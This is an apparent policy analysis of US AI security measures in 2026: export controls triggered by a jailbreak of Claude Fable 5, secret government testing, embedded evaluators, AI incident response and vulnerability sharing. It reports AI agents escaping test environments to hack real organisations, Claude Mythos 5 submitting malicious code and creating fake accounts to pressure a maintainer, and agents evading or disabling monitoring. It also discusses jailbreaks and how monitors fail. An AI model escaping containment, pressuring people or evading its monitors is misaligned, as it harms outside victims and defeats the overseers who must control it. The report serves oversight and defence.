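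Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected before most of Congress had taken an interest. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the NSA should help protect critical infrastructure, but argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. His main example was the DeepSeek research, which helps businesses avoid insecure models. CAISI soon resumed publishing that kind of research, so the letter's argument about the wider research community is now more relevant.

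### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong cyber safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

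Such a result is only partly reassuring. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would still have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of finding none in 3,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each tried for an hour after the model's release would find about ten. Anthropic itself said someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

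The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

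Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but it named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could easily have contradicted it. The Commerce Department published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic's account is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything that withdrawing Fable 5 denied them. An official who had only just seen the report would not have known this, so a short pause could have been reasonable while experts checked how far the bypass went. Keeping the public version off the market for more than two weeks is harder to justify.

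The control also hurt users the government wanted to help. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos and was among those affected. On June 26, Lutnick exempted about 100 trusted organizations from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

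### Doubtful legal ground

The Commerce Department's reasoning surprised lawyers. The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had previously tried to control only the weights.

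The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A legal technology company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

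A court might still have ruled for the government, since judges often defer to it on national security. This uncertainty gives other developers a reason to cooperate even if they think they would win, because a lawsuit takes months and a new model can become outdated in that time. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company told the government who the partners were, and said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. It released the models more widely on July 9.

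The start of the Fable 5 case is the most awkward fact for government testing. Government testers had worked with the model before launch, but the Commerce Department pulled it after launch because another company had complained. CAISI helped settle the matter. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI published no report that would let anyone check this.

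### The price of stronger filters

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block 9,999, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Many of them might come from programmers trying to make their own software safer. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these errors. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a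 minor jailbreak unlocks only those and not the dangerous ones.

The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much more can the user do than with tools that are already available?
- How many kinds of attack does the jailbreak work for?
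- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Based on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would rate very low on the first question. A common scale would help officials, but they should be cautious about letting the companies write it alone, because a developer will usually prefer a scale that makes its own model's failures look minor.

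### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to show the document to anyone else.

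Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly specify what those capabilities or risks are. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

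This last choice makes the results more accurate, because a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in training. But it leaves little time to fix a serious problem, and it does nothing about risks that arise while a company uses a new model internally. Someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm as an agent inside the company, months before the government sees it.

The framework excludes open models. A source told Axios that it is meant for companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and Chinese developers have no such wish. The exclusion makes some practical sense, since anyone can keep using an open model after its release. But the government could still have offered to test American open models before release, when a warning would be most useful because the developer cannot recall the weights afterward.

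The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early December, the White House had apparently still not released the framework or a list of covered models or trusted partners. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have gone through the process, or whether it has delayed or changed any release.

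### What secrecy protects

The White House official who confirmed the framework defended keeping it private, telling Axios that even unclassified information is not something "we are going to broadcast … to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

There are better arguments for secrecy, but they apply to some parts of the system much more than to others.

| Information | How disclosure could help attackers or distort tests | What outsiders lose if it stays secret |
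|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Reveals unrepaired flaws; lets developers train on the answers | A chance to find bad tasks and grading errors |
| Threshold for a covered model | Lets a developer aim for a score just below it | A way to predict which models will be covered |
| Scores of each model | Shows criminals which model is most worth jailbreaking | Evidence for buyers, researchers and Congress |
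| Rules for access and confidentiality | Little, if the rules omit details of secure facilities | Fair notice for companies that the White House did not invite |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Little | A way to detect favoritism |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark tasks. If the NSA tests models on flaws that manufacturers have not fixed, publishing the tasks would give attackers a list of targets. Scores are less sensitive, and the White House could hardly argue that they are always too dangerous to release, since developers already advertise their models' abilities and CAISI published the scores of several American models in its report on GLM-5.2.

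Keeping the rules and criteria secret seems to have little security value, and critics with very different politics have objected to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute argued that an unpublished, voluntary framework would reassure nobody (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, also complained in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the leaked parts leave out many of the main concerns about AI safety.

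Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported the worry that secrecy gives an advantage to the companies the White House invited. An invited company can plan its release date around the review and knows what security the government promises for its model. A smaller competitor may learn only at the last moment that the government wants 30 days for the review. Many small developers will never build a model powerful enough to be covered, but those that come close have the greatest need to know the rules.

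Secrecy also makes the agencies' mistakes harder to correct. Outsiders have found wrong answer keys and scoring bugs in public benchmarks, and there is no reason to expect fewer errors in a classified benchmark that agencies had to build in 60 days. Other cleared experts could look for those errors, but only if asked.

### A proposal for independent assessors

Mingyan Liu suggested a way to do this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). Liu mainly objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. Liu therefore proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, private or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government, to assess the evaluation standards. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,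 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security center at MITRE.

These centers already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would be judging. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when an independent assessor checks a cloud service for government use.

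Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organization does. For example, any company that runs part of the electric grid and can keep the model secure might qualify. A small utility could then apply without having contacts in the federal government, and a rejected one could ask which requirement it had not met.

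Publishing the criteria is the easier half of the proposal and has few drawbacks. The assessors would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and pays for much of their work. A laboratory might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark is flawed, but even a cautious assessor would probably catch some errors that the NSA had missed. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money, and it would be hard to fit into a 30-day review. However, an assessor could examine the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then check only the cases near the threshold.

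### The evaluators inside the companies

Two developers gave private evaluators more access while the government was publishing less. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

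| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with other agencies | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | The government, which has reportedly halted reports |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials from several agencies | Covered closed models, for up to 30 days | The government; the benchmark is classified |
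| Anthropic | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's employees can see | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI | Four organizations | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organization a broad view, which should help it notice a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement gives each of four organizations with different skills a narrower view. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, while Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people. Four teams are more likely to disagree in public, but they could also miss a problem that none of them was assigned to look for. The right to ask for delays under OpenAI's arrangement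 may matter a lot, because a warning is much less useful after the model has been on sale for two months.

Such access had already revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. On October 22, METR reported that it had spent three weeks with Redwood Research, another safety organization, testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. A review of nearly finished models would probably miss internal risks like these.

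These evaluators cannot replace government testers. They may know a great deal about how models deceive or escape monitoring, but they lack the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers and the government's classified data on weapons. They also lack the legal powers of a bank examiner, whom a bank cannot ask to leave. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these arrangements voluntarily and could let them lapse, and other developers do not have to admit anyone.

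## AI incident response and vulnerability sharing

Tests before release miss some failures in AI systems, so the White House also wanted agencies to prepare for those failures. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted the plan's reasoning that good planning would limit the damage to critical services when an AI system fails. In summer 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. By then NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents but had not revised its standard guide.

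### Why AI complicates the response

Incident response is the handling of a security breach or serious malfunction. A response team detects the problem, contains it, removes the cause, restores service and works out how to prevent a repeat. For example, if a hospital finds malware on a billing computer, the team disconnects the computer, deletes the malware, restores the files from a clean backup and fixes the flaw that let it in. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued at the workshop that each phase "requires rethinking" when the target is a model or an autonomous agent, according to the program published by NIST (2026).

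Suppose the same hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and the model marks a description of a heart attack as routine. Nothing has crashed, so the hospital may not notice until a patient complains. When the team runs the message again, the model may get it right, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the failure happens once in 500 runs, the team has only an 18% chance of seeing it in 100 repeats (1 − 0.998^100). 100 correct answers after a repair are also weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired model would give 100 correct answers 82% of the time.

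Removing the cause is also harder. If the model learned the mistake from bad training data, the team cannot remove that data's influence the way it would delete a malicious file, because training has spread it across the model's weights. Going back to an older version helps only if the developer trained that version before the bad data arrived, and a hospital that rents the model has no way of knowing when that was.

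Containment can also cause harm. If the model sorts 2,000 messages a day and misjudges one in 200, it makes ten mistakes a day. Switching it off would leave 1,200 messages unread each day if the nurses have time for only 800. Saul (2026) advised organizations to decide before an incident what they can isolate "without breaking production" and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The Japanese government's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warned that organizations that can't tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. The hospital might avoid this by sending every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse and leaving the rest to the model.

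### Standards and portable kits

The White House told NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams' standards, procedures and equipment account for AI. Its example of equipment was "fly-away kits", the portable tools that a team takes to a victim's site.

NIST's main response was a workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. It published the results in November in Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists an update to NIST's general incident response guide and possible new resources for model developers as future work.

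That guide, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), came out three months before the plan. The previous revision dates from 2012, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Developers release new models every few months, so a short supplement on AI would be more useful than another full revision after a similar gap. NIST also must decide what the guide should cover. Nelson distinguished incidents in which an AI system is the victim from those in which it is a tool, such as when it is used to write better phishing emails. The working definition that NIST shares with a CISA playbook covers AI as the victim or target. The hospital's misjudged message would fall outside it, because nobody attacked the model.

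An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), had a usable document sooner. Its *AI Incident Response Framework*, released in March 2026, includes sample playbooks, or step-by-step procedures, for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking.

CAISI's list of announcements up to early December doesn't mention the kits. An ordinary kit lets a team copy a hacked computer's hard drive and examine it. A kit for AI incidents would also have to record the model's exact version, settings and instructions, and every action it took. The team could then rerun an incident on its own machine if it involved an open-weight model, but not a closed one, because the developer keeps the weights. For closed models, an agreement that lets the team reach one of the developer's engineers by phone at night would probably help more than any equipment.

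### CISA's playbooks and staff

CISA published its incident and vulnerability playbooks for civilian federal agencies in 2021. The White House wanted CISA to revise the playbooks to cover AI and to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult the agency's chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI, as appropriate.

The duty to consult makes sense because a security officer may know the agency's network well but not which services depend on a particular model. But it could slow the response. If the chief AI officer takes one hour to reply, the privacy official two and CAISI four, asking them one after another takes seven hours, compared with four if they are all asked at once. A good playbook would let the security officer contain the problem immediately and consult the others afterward. CAISI is a small testing center and would need people on call if agencies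 had to consult it on weekends.

CISA (2025) announced the similarly named AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in the last week of the Biden administration, six months before the plan. The playbook explains how companies, agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA does with that information. It is not a guide to how a federal agency should handle its own incident.

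CISA has to do this work with about 30% fewer employees than it had at the start of 2025, when it had roughly 3,300. SecurityWeek reported that only 888 of its 2,341 employees, or about 38%, were working during the Department of Homeland Security shutdown that began on February 14, 2026, though those furloughs were temporary. Helping several agencies through incidents at the same time takes many more people than rewriting a playbook, and those people also have to learn how AI systems fail.

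### Guidance for companies

The White House also told DHS to issue and maintain guidance for companies on responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. On November 30, 2026, CISA, a DHS agency, issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out cyberattacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA said these tools use familiar techniques against familiar flaws but let attackers work faster and reach more organizations. The next day, the FBI promoted Countershift, a six-step program meant to help organizations prepare for attacks and report them sooner.

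The alert can help a water utility defend its ordinary computers against criminals who use AI. If the AI system that schedules the utility's pumps starts following instructions in a stranger's email, that is a different problem, closer to what the directive calls "AI-specific". CISA's October guidance on AI agents, written with CAISI and the NSA, covers failures of the AI system itself, but it is mainly for the companies that train and test the most capable agents.

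### Sharing vulnerabilities

The Action Plan has two directives on sharing AI vulnerabilities. Federal agencies are to tell companies about the vulnerabilities they know of through existing channels, and DOD, DHS and ODNI are to encourage responsible sharing as part of their work under Executive Order 14306.

Trump signed that order on June 6, 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out. It gave the three agencies until November 1, 2025, to bring AI vulnerabilities into their existing procedures for managing software flaws. This included tracking incidents and sharing signs that someone had compromised an AI system. The order was therefore firmer than the directive, which only asked the agencies to "encourage" sharing. But the order dealt with internal procedures, so an agency could comply without publishing anything.

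Companies are more willing to share information if they know they won't be sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from many lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack in the way the law prescribes. The law lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later. By 2026, the protection was due to run only through September, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. A company considering a year-long sharing program that August could count on legal protection for only a few weeks.

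The law also fits some AI vulnerabilities poorly, because Congress wrote it with hacking in mind. It clearly covers a warning about a malicious file that takes over an AI agent. But a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus doesn't threaten any computer, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that the law covers a warning about it.

DHS has set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for confidential discussions with critical infrastructure companies. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the council's charter omits its predecessor's liability protections. Errol Weiss, the health industry group's chief security officer, said the government had to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Companies want as much immunity as they can get, but too much could protect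 a careless company from lawsuits by people it harmed. Congress could avoid this by protecting the act of sharing while leaving companies liable for the incident.

### Mandatory reporting

Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting, by contrast, is a formal notice to a designated government body about a particular incident.

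The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). But CISA first has to finish the rule that puts the law into effect. It missed the legal deadline, and the DHS shutdown caused further delay. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November. In the meantime, CISA had expanded its reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

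Even after the rule takes effect, a developer might not have to report a breach caused by its own AI agent. If the agent broke into a power company during a test, the power company might have to report the breach within 72 hours, although the developer knew more about it.

### The AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. Banks, hospitals and electric utilities have had them for years. The White House wanted DHS to work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an ISAC for AI security threats.

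On February 3, 2026, more than six months after the plan's release, CISA official Nick Andersen described the AI-ISAC that the White House had asked DHS to establish as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen said the government wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A separate organization was already using the name AI-ISAC. It had announced its launch in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), and held a launch webinar in October 2025.

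IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, questioned whether a new one was necessary and argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centers. Their members already trust each other, and a hospital's small security team would rather follow one stream of warnings than two. IT-ISAC also has an interest in avoiding a new competitor.

The best argument for a new center is that banks, hospitals and utilities often use the same few AI models, so a flaw that a bank discovers may matter to a hospital the same day. Twenty industry centers would need 190 connections (20 × 19/2) to exchange AI warnings directly with one another, but only 20 through a central hub. The hub could be a small office that serves the existing centers and has no corporate members of its own. This would address most of IT-ISAC's objection and cost less than a full ISAC.

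The White House has since started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about AI cyber threats. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, it had already begun receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritizing patches when the administration described it publicly. Gold Eagle could do part of the job intended for the AI-ISAC. But patches mainly fix ordinary software, so a clearinghouse built to prioritize them may be less useful for dealing with unwanted behavior that a language model has learned.

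### The breaches of summer 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Hugging Face was one of the victims. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. They were guessing, but it is worrying that the companies' monitoring was too weak to rule this out.

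The same problem arose in July during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Testers often have good reasons for both settings, but together they make an escape more dangerous.

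The 72-hour reporting rule was unfinished, and the existing arrangements for responding to incidents were mostly private. Critics complained that Anthropic and OpenAI relied too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, both to test their models and to respond to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. They asked why the companies did not use established incident response firms. The companies probably chose METR and Redwood because they know more about how AI agents misbehave. But a breach by an AI agent also requires determining what the intruder accessed or changed and helping the victim recover, which established firms know more about.

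Several federal bodies became involved, but the plan's directives had not put any of them in charge of investigating such a breach. CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on October 16. The Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Unlike CAISI, the commission can demand records, but its job is to decide whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and it would not normally explain to other developers how to prevent another escape.

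### The key practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that only use such agents may also apply it. Johnson called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments for AI models.

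The guidance's central term is "control incident", which means that an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and thereby breaks the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. The NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory would meet the guidance's definition but might not meet the press release's.

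If an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance counts the agent as following instructions, so the hijacking is not itself a control incident. Hijacking needs a different remedy from an agent that goes too far on its own, because better protection against attackers won't help with the latter. In the first hours of an incident, the response team may not know which problem it has, but it has to stop the agent either way and can classify the incident later.

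The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident but did not. If one escape attempt in 20 succeeds, a company that has had five escapes has probably also had about 95 failed attempts, so it would miss most of the evidence if it studied only the escapes.

The practices follow five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organization and its staff |
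| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analyzing evidence; limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

To see how the directives would work, suppose a company is testing whether an AI agent can break into a simulated bank, and the agent escapes the test environment and enters a real company's server.

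Good preparation might have prevented this. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access it needs and telling it clearly where its task ends. Where possible, they also recommend an allowlist, which blocks every address except those the agent may reach. This is safer than a list of forbidden addresses because nobody has to foresee every place the agent might go. Allowed traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and should restrict any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop that the companies' test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring over the summer.

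The company should also have practiced its response, decided how to score an incident's severity, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Outsiders need this channel because a victim may notice the agent before the company does. For example, a server administrator might see strange activity coming from the AI company's network.

The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading companies do almost exactly this, because their tests produce more data than people can read. Combining AI monitoring with human review is feasible, though. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, an agent escapes in 20 of them, and an AI monitor catches 90% of the escapes but also flags 0.5% of the harmless runs. People would have to check about 518 alarms, of which 18 would be real, and they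 would never see the other two escapes. To catch those, the company would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the gateway.

The two practices in the response stage can conflict, because shutting the agent down quickly limits the damage but may erase the record of what it was doing. A company can avoid this conflict by continuously recording the agent's activity somewhere the agent can't reach. It should fix the containment before resuming the test. According to Johnson, the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in the decision to pause or restart, once they know the risks. Executives have the authority to stop a project, which engineers may lack, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to restart it.

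Several of these recommendations depend on work the agencies have yet to do. The agencies list common severity scores and the safe use of AI to test critical systems by attacking them as areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, developers can rate similar escapes differently, from minor to serious.

### What the victim gets

The last stage offers the weakest protection to people outside the AI company. The practices call for coordinating with affected parties, but companies are not legally required to follow them. Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

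The objection is somewhat harsh, since the agencies did include affected parties and the channel for outside reports, but it has merit because the developer usually has the best record of what happened. Suppose the agent enters a small company's server on the first of the month, and the developer tells the company on the 20th. If the company keeps its network records for only 14 days, the records of the break-in are gone. It can't find out on its own which files the agent opened, so it may have to warn every customer. Voluntary guidance gives it no right to the developer's records. A legal duty to notify victims quickly and give them the relevant records would help the small company more than any of the plan's directives on incidents.

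### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

People use "AI vulnerability" for two kinds of weakness that need different treatment: weaknesses in AI systems, such as a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, and weaknesses that AI finds in other software.

The person who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the developer privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes the details. A flaw in an AI model may have no complete patch. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a determined attacker may find a way around either. A jailbreak may also work on competitors' models, so the finder has to warn several companies. If the model has open weights, copies without the fix will remain in use.

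When AI finds flaws in ordinary software, the usual procedure still works, but there can be more flaws than people can fix promptly. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that defenders can use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code. If an AI system finds 500 real flaws in a free software project whose volunteers can repair 40 a month, the repairs will take more than a year. An attacker with a similar system could find many of the same flaws in the meantime. Somebody has to decide which flaws to repair first, and Gold Eagle has begun to do this kind of work.

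In an extreme example, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

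Here the AI models worked as intended, and the flaw was in mathematics that many organizations use. No single manufacturer can issue a patch, so each organization has to replace the affected cryptography in its own systems. Keeping the details secret gives them time, but a bank with 1,000 systems then cannot tell which ones to fix first. The bank does know to move them to the newer US post-quantum standards, which the companies said were unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

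## AI assurance in defense and intelligence agencies

The White House used the plan's two directives on secure-by-design AI to ask the Department of Defense (DOD), which the administration calls the Department of War, to keep refining its guidance on responsible and generative AI, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish a standard on AI assurance, or the evidence for trusting a system. DOD has since changed what it means by responsible AI, and ODNI has not publicly released the standard.

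### The Pentagon's toolkits

In 2020, DOD adopted principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 strategy known as the Pathway set out 64 lines of effort for applying them, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Responsible AI Toolkit turns the principles into tasks for a program manager. DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released it in 2023 as an online platform with modular assessments, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023). For example, a manager buying software that finds military trucks in drone video would list the legal and ethical concerns, assign someone to handle each, and turn the concerns into measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of mistaking buses for trucks. The team would then look for ways to reduce the risks,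 test the software against the targets, record its decisions, and keep monitoring the software in use. In December 2024, CDAO added a toolkit for generative AI.

It is unclear who maintains the toolkits now. The job belonged to CDAO's Responsible AI Division, but GAO describes that division's work in the past tense. CDAO officials told GAO that one branch plans to write or adjust AI policy and another plans to collect lessons from the Responsible AI tools, which suggests the work has moved within the office. CDAO does not appear to have announced a new version of either toolkit or withdrawn them.

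The office also has too few people with the right skills. GAO recommended that it address its Responsible AI workforce needs, and that it define roles and set how often to meet for the forum where DOD's components discuss these issues. DOD reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. If each took one specialist two weeks to review, reviewing them all would take about 16 specialists a year.

In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that prioritizes speed. According to GAO, responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. For example, a developer's policy might forbid using its model to select targets. A commander has good reason to object, because a model that refuses a lawful order in combat is unreliable. But removing the restriction provides no evidence that the model can tell a bus from a truck. The strategy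 doesn't seem to have replaced the older guidance, since GAO still describes the Pathway's division of duties as current.

### The missing intelligence standard

ODNI set out its rules for AI in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that Avril Haines signed three days before Trump took office. Each intelligence agency must appoint a chief AI officer, register its models, and test and audit them. A chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community writes the detailed standards. The standard the White House requested could have specified how to test a model and how well it must perform, which the directive mostly leaves to each agency.

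There is no public sign that ODNI issued the standard. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows a standard under the directive on sourcing but none under the directive on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' list of publicly disclosed directives didn't include one in July 2026 either. ODNI may have issued the standard on a classified network. However, in March 2026 it was still developing an AI policy framework "and accompanying standards", according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), so the standard was probably unfinished eight months after the plan.

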